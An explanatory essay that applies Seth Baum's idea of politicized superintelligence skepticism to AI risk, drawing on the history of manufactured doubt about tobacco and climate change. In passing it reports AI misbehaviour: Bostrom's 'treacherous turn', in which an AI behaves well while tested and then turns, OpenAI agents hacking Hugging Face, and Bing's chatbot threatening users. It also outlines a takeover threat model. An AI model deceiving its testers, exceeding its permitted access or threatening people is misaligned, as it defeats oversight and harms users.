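# Politicized skepticism about superintelligence and manufactured doubt about AI risk

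## Superintelligence, its skeptics and the idea of politicized doubt

Superintelligence is a possible future form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be much more capable than humans in all major respects. Some researchers believe that it could wipe out humanity. Superintelligence skepticism is doubt that anyone will build it, that it would be dangerous, or that it deserves attention now. Science depends on skeptics, and much of this doubt is sincere. But companies that sell harmful products have often paid to spread doubt about the harm, a practice that the tobacco industry began in the 1950s. Seth Baum (2018) argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* that AI companies and other groups could do the same.

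When a public figure says that an AI takeover is nothing to fear, it is hard for people who follow the news to tell whether this is an honest opinion or part of a campaign. They usually have little more than the remark to judge by.

Several such remarks came in the autumn of 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the latest alarm largely to September 8, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the AI industry, replied on television that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He added that people who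 spread such fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang accepted safety as a legitimate concern but considered it mainly a matter for engineers, and that he wanted lawmakers to apply existing law before rushing into new rules for AI.

Yann LeCun went further, telling Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes (the closed environments where developers test programs) and said the agents had done exactly what their makers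 asked. He also said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push".

Huang sells chips and LeCun runs an AI company, AMI Labs, so both have something to lose from public alarm. Both gave reasons for their skepticism, but each also responded to a warning partly by questioning the motives of the people who gave it. Listeners therefore have to weigh suspicions about the motives of both sides.

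### What superintelligence is, and why some people fear it

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. Fitch's interview with him, *Letter from Utopia*, starts from this definition. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is therefore not superintelligent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, though not necessarily better than people do. Many researchers see it as a step towards superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how the later steps might go. Intelligent machines would design more intelligent machines, which would design still better ones, until they were far ahead of us. Good thought this "intelligence explosion"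 would make the intelligent machine the last invention people ever needed, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The argument for catastrophe starts with the difficulty of specifying goals. People give an AI a goal that does not quite match what they want, and the AI pursues it anyway. If the AI is far more powerful than any human institution, nobody can stop it once this pursuit starts to kill people. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site, where construction workers kill ants in great numbers because the ants are in the way, not out of hatred. A superintelligence would not need a robot body, since it could act through any electronic device within its reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites, faster than people could follow.

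Bostrom argues that testing the machine first may not be enough, because an AI clever enough to know it is being tested may behave well until the test is over. He calls this the treacherous turn. Ben Goertzel, who builds AGI systems, thinks developers who examined an AI before it became superintelligent would more likely discover its bad values, because an immature system would reveal them before it had learned to deceive anyone. Baum points out that each could be right about a different system.

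Fear of superintelligence can also do harm. A well-designed superintelligence might solve many of the world's problems and avert other disasters, so a society that gave it up because of a bad argument could lose a great deal.

### Three separate doubts

Baum sorts the skeptics by what they doubt. Some doubt that superintelligence is possible. The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that it would require a more advanced class of computing than humans or existing AI can produce. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, accepted that machines might surpass human intelligence, but not that they would far exceed it. The philosopher David Chalmers replied to both that superintelligence may not need the more advanced class of computing, and that any limits on hardware and software may not be tight enough to rule it out.

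Other skeptics accept that superintelligence may be built but doubt that it would be dangerous. Goertzel, for example, expects good values to be somewhat hard to instill, but not extremely hard. The philosopher John Searle argued that an unconscious machine cannot decide to attack anybody, so people would have to program the harm in explicitly. Bostrom considers consciousness irrelevant, since a machine could cause the harm while pursuing some other aim. LeCun also mostly disputes the danger, but he adds a claim about pace. According to the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity. In his view, they mostly reproduce what people already know, except in mathematics and software. He expects AI to improve gradually, field by field, which he thinks rules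 out the sudden arrival of an overwhelming machine.

The remaining doubt is about priorities. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought superintelligence unlikely within 25 years and so not yet worth attention. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve work today. Another version of the doubt is that attention to extreme risks crowds out more urgent problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but puts more urgent harms first, especially while researchers are short of resources. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), written for the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp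 also take long-term risks seriously but object to a debate driven by extreme positions.

People can hold one of these doubts without holding the others. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) notes that people who think superintelligence is impossible will typically agree that it could do harm if it existed. A much more capable model weakens the case that superintelligence is impossible or remote, but doesn't by itself settle whether it would be dangerous. Huang's remark shows why a listener should identify the exact claim before judging the speaker. He was talking about 2030, so a person could agree with him completely and still be afraid of what AI might do by 2040.

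The argument alone does not show what interest lies behind it. Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) cite Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg as all complaining that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. Gebru is a prominent critic of the large technology companies, while Clegg was for years a senior executive at Meta.

### Intellectual and politicized skepticism

Baum came to the subject from climate change, the topic of his doctoral dissertation in geography, according to Baum's *Bio*. He and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank, in 2011, as Baum (2015) told an online forum, and he still directs it. In Baum's *October Newsletter* of 2018, he wrote that researchers had studied the public debate over global warming in great detail, while debates over AI had "barely been studied at all". He wanted to apply the lessons of that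 research to AI. The result was two papers in the journal *Information* that began the literature on this topic. *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* sets out the problem. GCRI's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* describes the second paper as a follow-up to the first, on how to keep falsehoods from spreading and how to correct those that have spread.

In the first paper, Baum mainly asked what might happen in the future, whereas most work on organized doubt is historical. He claimed only that politicized doubt about superintelligence was worth studying, and he declined to say which beliefs were correct. GCRI's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a summary of the paper, reports some political use of this doubt in 2018, but nothing near the scale of politicized doubt about climate change.

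Baum's own position matters here because he studies catastrophe for a living, and about the near term he is something of a skeptic himself. In May 2018, according to Project Syndicate's *Seth Baum*, he thought the danger from smart machines was high enough to merit a concerted policy response. By July 2026 he thought it unlikely that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, would imminently take over, though with "some worrying uncertainty". Baum (2026) also lists his 2024 study of takeover risk, in which the language models of the time fell short on all seven parts of his framework.

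His central distinction is between intellectual skepticism, which people voice to understand the subject better, and politicized skepticism, which they voice in public to achieve something else, such as defeating a regulation or protecting a research budget. The two can be worded identically, since a puzzled scientist and a lobbyist trying to defeat a bill can both point out, accurately, that nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI will be.

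Baum admits that the line between intellectual and political skepticism is blurry, since the same remark can serve both aims. Career interests can influence a scientist's honest doubts without the scientist noticing, and a person who speaks for political ends may believe every word. He cites Upton Sinclair's observation that a man has trouble understanding something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Baum's criticism is of fixing the conclusion first and fitting the analysis to it, which sincere people also do, so calling skepticism politicized does not amount to calling it a lie.

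Politicized skepticism is not necessarily false or harmful. Baum accepts that the skeptics may be right about superintelligence, and that regulation could be counterproductive even if the risk is large, in which case doubt that blocked it would have done some good. He worries because harm tended to follow when earlier industries used doubt in this way.

His definition is also wide enough to cover citizens who distrust assurances about vaccines, religious activists who dispute evolution, and governments that cast doubt on embarrassing events. It would even cover a professor who writes a newspaper column purely to stop a law she sincerely thinks is foolish. Because the term covers so many cases, it is reasonable for describing a debate but poorly suited to accusing anyone.

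### Misinformation, disinformation and manufactured doubt

One narrower term is misinformation, which is false information spread with or without intent to mislead. Baum gives the example of the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an AGI. A survey from the period had found 45, including one at Harvard. Baum grants that Pinker may well have been unaware of them. Pinker was wrong, but nothing in the episode shows that he meant to mislead.

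Baum defines misinformation more broadly than most people would. When two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, and he counts the false one as misinformation even while nobody can tell which it is. The logic is sound, but the definition doesn't help a listener decide which claim to believe, and it would treat researchers who were merely wrong as spreaders of misinformation. The label is more useful for claims that someone can check today.

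Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. According to a 2017 study that Baum cites, the oil company ExxonMobil expressed extensive doubt about climate change in its newspaper advertisements but much less in its internal communications and peer-reviewed papers. The gap suggests that the company knew of the risk and misled the public about it. Without the internal documents, outsiders could only have suspected this.

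Manufactured doubt is an organized effort to make a risk look less settled than the evidence shows, usually to prevent regulation. The sugar industry, for example, drew attention away from sugar's role in heart and metabolic disease by pointing to dietary fat, a plausible alternative cause. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compares this case with four others. Such an effort can mislead people considerably without an outright falsehood, by influencing which findings they hear about and how often.

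Goldberg and Vandenberg's own definition is stricter, requiring the deliberate misrepresentation of "knowable facts and empirical evidence". That suits tobacco and sugar better than superintelligence, about which much less is knowable. A campaign about superintelligence would have more room to misrepresent the state of expert opinion, for instance by presenting an open dispute as settled. Goldberg and Vandenberg also concede that an organization's intent cannot always be determined, and that their judgments of willful deceit relied on how they interpreted other writers' wording.

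Manufactured doubt is an organized effort, so a single remark cannot establish it. Huang's "0% chance" might be a sincere guess, an exaggeration or salesmanship. Evidence of a campaign would have to come from outside the interview: payments, coordination with others, or private documents that contradict the public statements.

Such a campaign can work without liars, by finding people who already have doubts and giving them a larger audience. In the 1950s the tobacco industry persuaded much of the press, including Edward Murrow, one of the most respected broadcasters in America, to present the link between smoking and cancer as a debate between scientists. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway speculate that Murrow, a smoker who later died of lung cancer, may have been glad to hear that the case was unproven. If they are right, he believed what he told his audience. Baum thinks other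 people could likewise make dishonest use of an honest researcher's skepticism about superintelligence.

People who are paid to argue a position can still be right. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. Goldberg and Vandenberg list personal attacks on opponents among the tactics of doubt manufacturers, and class them as the *ad hominem* fallacy, which is attacking the arguer instead of the argument. It is still a fallacy when the arguer is a lobbyist. But payment is a good reason to check a claim more carefully and to ask what else the payer's experts found, because a company can mislead people with true statements if it publicizes only the convenient findings.

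## How industries manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate change

The tobacco companies left the fullest record of how an industry manufactures doubt. Lawsuits and leaks have put more than 40 million pages of their papers online. The historian Allan Brandt studied many of them, along with the files of the industry's public relations firm, before testifying for the US government in *United States v. Philip Morris*, its case against the cigarette makers. *Written Direct*, the text of his testimony, argues for one side, but much of its evidence comes from what executives and their advisers wrote at the time.

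### Tobacco

Lung cancer was virtually unknown as a cause of death in 1900. It killed an estimated 4,000 Americans in 1935 and nearly three times as many in 1945. Cigarette consumption had risen first, from about 49 per person in 1900 to more than 1,300 in 1930. This correlation proved little by itself, because doctors had also become better at diagnosing cancer, more people were living long enough to get it, and other possible causes, such as cars and asphalt, had spread too. Around 1950, research teams in the United States and Britain compared lung cancer patients with similar people who did not have the disease, and found that the patients were more likely to have smoked. But sick people might exaggerate how much they had smoked, so the British researchers, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, asked some 40,000 doctors about their smoking and then tracked who fell ill.

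In September 1953 Joseph Garland, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, thought the link between smoking and lung cancer was strong enough to count as "proof within the everyday meaning of the word". Three months later the American researcher Ernst Wynder reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice gave most of them tumors. Popular magazines covered the research, and tobacco sales and share prices fell.

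Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, invited the heads of the other large companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York on December 14, 1953. Only Liggett declined. The executives had stopped meeting in 1939 after a conviction for price fixing, but they now feared the cancer findings more than the antitrust laws. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose staff wrote that "there is only one problem – confidence, and how to establish it".

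The executives wanted a committee to give out information. John Hill, the firm's head, warned them that merely calling the harm unproven would look self-serving, and suggested that they pay for research instead. So they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. It introduced itself on January 4, 1954, in *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers. The sponsors told readers that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about them, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity". Lung cancer does have several causes, but the sponsors left out how strongly the evidence already pointed to smoking as one of them.

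The committee's offices were one floor below Hill & Knowlton's in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Its executive director came from the firm and had no scientific background. Its first chairman, Timothy Hartnett, was a retired president of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. The day after the Plaza meeting, Hartnett had written that one of the roughest hurdles ahead would be "how to handle significantly negative research results".

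Some of those results came from the industry's own laboratories. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman isolated benzpyrene, a powerful carcinogen, from the smoke of Camel cigarettes, and wrote that the company needed a way to remove such compounds. By 1959 he had identified eight that caused cancer in mouse skin. Teague's review shows that the company had good reason to suspect that smoking caused lung cancer, but not that it knew, so a generous reader could attribute the Frank Statement to wishful thinking. It is much harder to excuse what R. J. Reynolds told the public after Rodgman's work in the same way.

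The best-known document dates from 1969, when someone at Brown & Williamson, probably a brand manager named Robert Pittman, wrote "Doubt is our product" and called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces the passage, which comes from a plan to print arguments about smoking and health in cigarette advertisements. The company then designed such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

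The memo is good evidence that the company meant to create a controversy in order to sell cigarettes. People often quote the line as a confession, but the first objective listed in a companion document was to remove the "false conviction" that cigarettes caused lung cancer. The author may have believed the conviction was false, or may have written what his superiors wanted to read. The chemists' reports are more useful evidence that people in the industry knew better.

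In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer, who worked for the tobacco industry's Tobacco Institute, told the institute's president that the industry had defended itself for nearly twenty years by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

Scholars call this the tobacco strategy, though the cigarette makers did not invent all of it. Sugar producers set up a foundation in 1943 to pay for research that supported their position. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954.

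### The physicists in Merchants of Doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Conway traced the strategy from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, and found some of the same people involved each time. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds fund medical research from 1979. In 1984 he founded a think tank, the George C. Marshall Institute, with the physicists Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg to defend President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. By the end of the decade they had turned to global warming, which they blamed largely on the sun. A fourth physicist, Fred Singer, disputed the evidence on acid rain, ozone, second-hand smoke and the climate.

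Oreskes and Conway describe these men as Cold War scientists who distrusted government control of the economy and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. On their account, industry money gave a larger audience to people who already had political reasons to doubt. That makes it hard to say how much of the doubt was manufactured, since the physicists might have voiced it anyway.

Some historical work disputes Oreskes and Conway's account of Nierenberg, who chaired the committee that wrote *Changing Climate*, the National Academy's 1983 report on carbon dioxide. They contend that the report's summary played down the concerns of the committee's natural scientists and favored its economists, who thought people could adapt. Nierenberg's son Nicolas, writing with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel in 2010, replied that the whole committee had agreed on the summary and that it matched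 other assessments of the time. Oreskes and Conway's case rests on the contrast between the summary and the scientists' chapters. But committees often agree on summaries that are blander than their chapters, so the contrast alone doesn't show that Nierenberg intended to mislead anyone.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argued in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that critics put too much blame on bad-faith dissent when policy stalls. People also disagree because they value different things or distrust the experts, and a public that accepted every finding about the climate could still refuse to pay for a remedy. This is a fair warning against attributing thirty years of climate politics to a few physicists. Still, historians can date the effects of some campaigns. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris, pursuing what it called a "sand in the gears"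 strategy, helped delay the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992.

### ExxonMobil's projections and its advertisements

The case against ExxonMobil depends less on anyone's politics, because researchers can compare what the company's scientists wrote with what it told the public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared them quantitatively, using 16 temperature projections found in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Seven of the documents were internal memos and five were peer-reviewed papers. The company's scientists modeled 12 of the projections themselves, usually with academic partners, and took the rest from other researchers.

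Supran and his colleagues digitized the graphs and checked each projection against measured temperatures up to 2019. A projection passed if, at 95% confidence, the difference between it and the measurements could be zero. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 passed. But a projection can fail this test because its author misjudged how much coal and oil the world would burn, even if the climate physics was right. A second test allows for that. It divides the warming by the change in radiative forcing (the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square meter) and scales the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

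implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Twelve of the 16 passed this test. When the researchers counted whole graphs and tables instead of separate emissions scenarios, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 the second. Their headline figure, that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate, comes from these results.

ExxonMobil's projections showed average warming of 0.20°C per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C, while eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and anything below zero is worse than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. ExxonMobil's scientists therefore knew about as much as other climate scientists, and their error ranges never included zero warming from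 human activity.

In public, ExxonMobil's leaders dismissed climate models. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. An internal Exxon memo had advised the company in 1988 to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

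An accurate forecast does not prove that the managers who read it believed it. In 1982 an Exxon document noted that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, which was reasonable at the time. The company's position became much harder to defend later. In ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, its scientists had estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, with a middle estimate of 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, announced in 1995 that researchers had detected it. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role.

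*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes 2017), which Baum cites, classified 187 documents by whether they acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused. To avoid judging old statements by later knowledge, the study did not count doubts about whether warming was real up to 1990 or doubts about its human cause up to 1995, the years when the IPCC reached those conclusions. Of the documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged human-caused climate change. Of the company's paid opinion-style advertisements in the *New York Times*, 12% acknowledged it and 81% expressed doubt.

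ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said activists had paid for and written it. The authors do have a stake in the dispute. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study, and both Supran and Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for divestment from fossil fuels. But the documents are public, so anyone who distrusts the authors can read them. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that ExxonMobil's formal critique did not dispute how he and Oreskes had classified any of the company's statements.

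In that critique, the company's vice president Vijay Swarup objected that the study covered less than 3% of the advertisements and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. He also cited a negative review by Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on content analysis. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4% of the advertisements took any position on climate change, and that the company had hired Neuendorf to help defend it in court. They also extended the analysis to 1,448 advertisements and reported that this reinforced their original finding.

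The objection about Mobil was the fairest, since a memo in Exxon's files can't show what Mobil knew when it bought its own advertisements. Supran and Oreskes responded by citing a 1983 Mobil report, which noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" but also warned that doubling carbon dioxide might raise average temperatures by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. The report shows that Mobil understood the danger and the possible effect on its business, though it is weaker evidence than Exxon's long series of projections.

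### The techniques

The tobacco and climate campaigns had several methods in common, most of which also have honest uses.

**Paying for distracting research.** The tobacco committee's grants went mainly to basic research on how cancers develop, which was real science but largely irrelevant to whether cigarettes caused lung cancer. The grants let the companies say they were looking for the answer while avoiding the studies most likely to provide it. Before the committee existed, many researchers had urged the industry to give its money to independent bodies such as the American Cancer Society, but the companies wanted control. One useful test of any industry research program is whether its results could count against the product.

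**Recruiting credentialed outsiders.** A company's denial is easy to dismiss, so doubt is more persuasive when it comes from someone with a reputation and no obvious stake. The Frank Statement promised an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". Seitz had led the US National Academy of Sciences, but he was a solid-state physicist, not an expert on climate or cancer. Outsiders sometimes notice what specialists have missed, but distinction in another field is no substitute for having worked on the question.

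**Demanding proof before action.** One way to manufacture doubt is to demand a very high standard of proof and present it as a requirement of science. In 1956, Charles Cameron, medical director of the American Cancer Society, asked what would satisfy those who still wanted laboratory proof. If they meant giving people lung cancer under controlled conditions, he hoped nobody would ever run the experiment. He said that if the same evidence had linked lung cancer to spinach instead of smoking, nobody would have objected to banning spinach. Raymond made a similar demand in 2000, when he wrote that the science was too uncertain to "justify drastic measures". How much evidence a measure needs depends on its cost and on the harm it might prevent, so reasonable people can disagree about the standard.

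**Exploiting journalistic balance.** Reporters who want to be fair look for someone on each side, so an industry that can supply a quotable doctor can get equal space for a minority view, even if almost all the research is against it. Brown & Williamson's memo described doubt as a means of "establishing a controversy", and the Frank Statement drew attention to "eminent doctors" who questioned the mouse experiments. Journalists were right to interview such doctors, but readers also needed to know how few they were.

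**Attacking scientists.** In 1996 Seitz accused Benjamin Santer, a lead author of the IPCC's report, of improperly changing a chapter after other scientists had approved it. Santer and his colleagues replied that he had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, as the rules required. The accusation could do damage whether or not it was true, because Santer had to explain editing procedures instead of discussing the climate.

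**Working through front groups.** The tobacco committee presented itself as a research body, although a public relations firm ran it. In climate politics, the money often went to existing organizations. In 2004 the Cato Institute, a think tank that ExxonMobil funded, published a report claiming that scientists who expected global cooling "had the upper hand" thirty years earlier. A later review, cited by Supran and colleagues, found that only about 14% of the relevant papers from 1965 to 1977 anticipated cooling. Unlike the tobacco committee, Cato is not a front group, since it has long favored small government and had its own reasons to oppose regulation. ExxonMobil's funding is worth disclosing, but it does not show that the company dictated the report.

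### What made these cases provable

Investigators could prove that the tobacco industry had manufactured doubt because they had three kinds of evidence. First, strong scientific evidence that smoking caused cancer let them show what the industry was obscuring. Epidemiologists, pathologists and animal researchers had reached that conclusion by different methods, and the American Cancer Society's study of more than 200,000 men found lung cancer deaths 24 times as common among smokers. Second, internal documents showed what the companies' own scientists had told them. Third, records showed how the campaign was organized, including the guest list at the Plaza and thousands of pages about the tobacco accounts in Hill's papers.

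Exxon's projections and ExxonMobil's advertisements support a similar case, though the evidence is weakest for Mobil. The case against the Marshall Institute's physicists is less complete. Their organization and public statements are well documented, but Oreskes and Conway rely more on the physicists' politics and associations than on private admissions that the science was right. Readers can accept that the physicists were badly wrong about the climate without concluding that they lied.

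Much of the evidence became public only decades later. Hill gave his papers to the Wisconsin Historical Society in 1964, but researchers could not use the client files until 1992. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* recounts how Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm serving Brown & Williamson, stole company papers that later reached Congress and a university. They included a 1963 memo by the company's top lawyer, which PBS considers evidence that senior executives knew of the dangers. Exxon's memos became public in 2015, almost forty years after the first was written. The 1998 settlement between US states and the cigarette makers dissolved the tobacco committee's successor, after the industry had used the two bodies for more than four decades.

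A smoker who read the Frank Statement in January 1954 could see who had signed it but could not have known about Teague's review or Hartnett's worry over negative results. The smoker's best check was the medical research, which already pointed strongly to cigarettes. Someone who hears a confident denial about superintelligence today can't make the same check, because there is no study of superintelligence comparable to Doll and Hill's study of smokers.

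## Who would gain from doubt about superintelligence

In 2018 Baum named four groups that might want to encourage doubt about superintelligence: AI companies, AI academics, public intellectuals with a story of progress to defend, and opponents of regulation in general. He also gave four reasons why their doubts might persuade the public even more effectively than the tobacco industry's had.

He saw no campaign at the time. The skeptics weren't buying advertisements, and few attacked the scholars they disagreed with. Etzioni quoted a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump but added a postscript apologizing for it.

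### Companies with profits to protect

Baum observed that companies generally dispute a risk only when their profits are at stake. In 2018, Baidu, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Uber had AGI projects, and they could have afforded a campaign as large as the tobacco industry's. But nobody knew how profitable AGI would be or how hard its owners would fight to protect it.

Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more on federal lobbying in early 2026 than ever before. This spending shows that the companies think the rules are worth fighting over, but not what they are telling lawmakers, since a company can lobby for a rule as well as against one.

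Baum expected companies mainly to question whether superintelligence would be dangerous, because they would still want to advertise its benefits. They might instead praise their own safety designs and cast doubt on their rivals', or deny that superintelligence was possible at all. It has become harder for a company to tell lawmakers that superintelligence is impossible if it tells investors that it is building it.

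Baum's evidence from 2018 was thin. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had both expressed skepticism. One commentator guessed that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as "always friendly and tame". Baum allowed that this might be conjecture, though Facebook was then in trouble over fake news and elections and had reason to play down any danger from computers. Only two of the 45 AGI projects in the survey he used were dismissive of the risks, but this offers limited reassurance, since ExxonMobil's scientists had not been dismissive of climate change either.

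A company that wants to avoid regulation can use other arguments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined 100 news articles, most of them about AI regulation, and recorded 249 instances of methods companies use to influence rules, research or public debate. Playing down risks was one of 27 such methods. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). An executive can make either argument while agreeing that superintelligence would be dangerous.

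The counts are rough. Each article's two readers had chosen exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their differences, and had none in common for 35. Birhane and her colleagues did not try to measure how much influence companies have. Still, the articles suggest that a campaign against AI rules could do without superintelligence skepticism.

### Academics who remember the AI winters

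An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it dry up after researchers have promised too much. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's predictions as early as 1965. In 1973 a critical review, the Lighthill report, led the British Science Research Council to sharply cut its support for AI. Expectations rose sharply again in the 1980s and collapsed towards the end of the decade. The term usually refers to this second collapse. Most researchers then turned to narrow AI, which does particular tasks, and left AGI to a small subfield. In 2008, some were still worried about another winter.

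A researcher who lived through earlier disappointments and cuts might doubt superintelligence because the problem has turned out to be much harder than clever people expected. They might also doubt it out of self-interest, because grand talk could lead to more of both. Only the self-interest makes the doubt political in Baum's sense, though the two reasons are hard to separate. Baum noticed a similar tension in nanotechnology, where predictions of molecular machines overshadowed more modest work on very small materials.

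His main example is a 2018 essay by Bentley, who told readers not to fear AI but to "marvel at the persistence and skill" of the specialists building it. This could be an attempt to protect the field or ordinary admiration. GCRI's summary of the paper says that some researchers "appear to profess" skepticism to protect their funding, which is a stronger claim than this example supports.

Baum thought the motive was already fading in 2018, since the boom rested on real accomplishments and AI researchers had no trouble finding work. It should be weaker now, though a crash could revive it. A partial test comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which asked more than 4,000 researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. About 5% named hype. If that worry came mainly from a wish to protect academic grants, it should be most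 common at universities, but researchers in companies named it more often (7% to 4%). It was also more common among people who rejected the idea that AGI is inevitable (10%) than among those who accepted it (2%). The simplest explanation is that people who don't expect AGI find the talk about it overblown.

### A story of progress and a dislike of rules

A public intellectual with no money at stake may still have a reason to dismiss the danger. Someone known for arguing that human life keeps getting better would find it awkward to accept that superintelligence might end it. Baum suspected this of Steven Pinker but had no documents about Pinker's motives. Similarly, a writer known for predicting decline has a reason to welcome alarming news about AI.

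Opponents of regulation were a major force behind earlier doubt campaigns, as the Cold War physicists were on climate change. Baum looked for similar convictions in the technology industry and found a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs. Most held the views of ordinary American liberals, except that they tended to oppose government regulation. He concluded that the industry had some potential for this kind of politics, though perhaps less than other industries.

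People who dislike regulation don't always doubt superintelligence. Baum cites Cass, a climate writer who used the prospect of superintelligence as a reason not to worry about global warming. A person's politics may therefore lead them to emphasize a risk in one debate and downplay it in another, depending on which rules are under discussion.

### When the experts build the product

Baum expected doubt about superintelligence to be persuasive partly because the people who understand the technology best are also the people who would build it. He compared this to having the agronomists who grow tobacco study its effect on cancer. In fact, outside experts assessed the dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels. The people who would build superintelligence, and their employers, have a direct interest in avoiding restrictions.

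This description fits better in 2026 than it did when he wrote it. Companies produced 90% of notable AI models by 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2021 the US government gave academic researchers $1.5 billion for non-defense AI research, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

But the builders have not become the united skeptics that Baum feared. Hubinger's warning about extinction, for example, came from inside Anthropic. O'Donovan and colleagues did find that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Self-interest could explain the difference, but so could daily experience with the technology or a tendency for worried people to avoid such jobs.

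Companies can prolong doubt by withholding their findings, without paying anyone to voice it, and this may be their bigger advantage. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that technology companies hold most of the data about their products' effects and bind their scientists with confidentiality agreements. They compare this to a world in which only the oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had good legal reasons to keep it private. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening some users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

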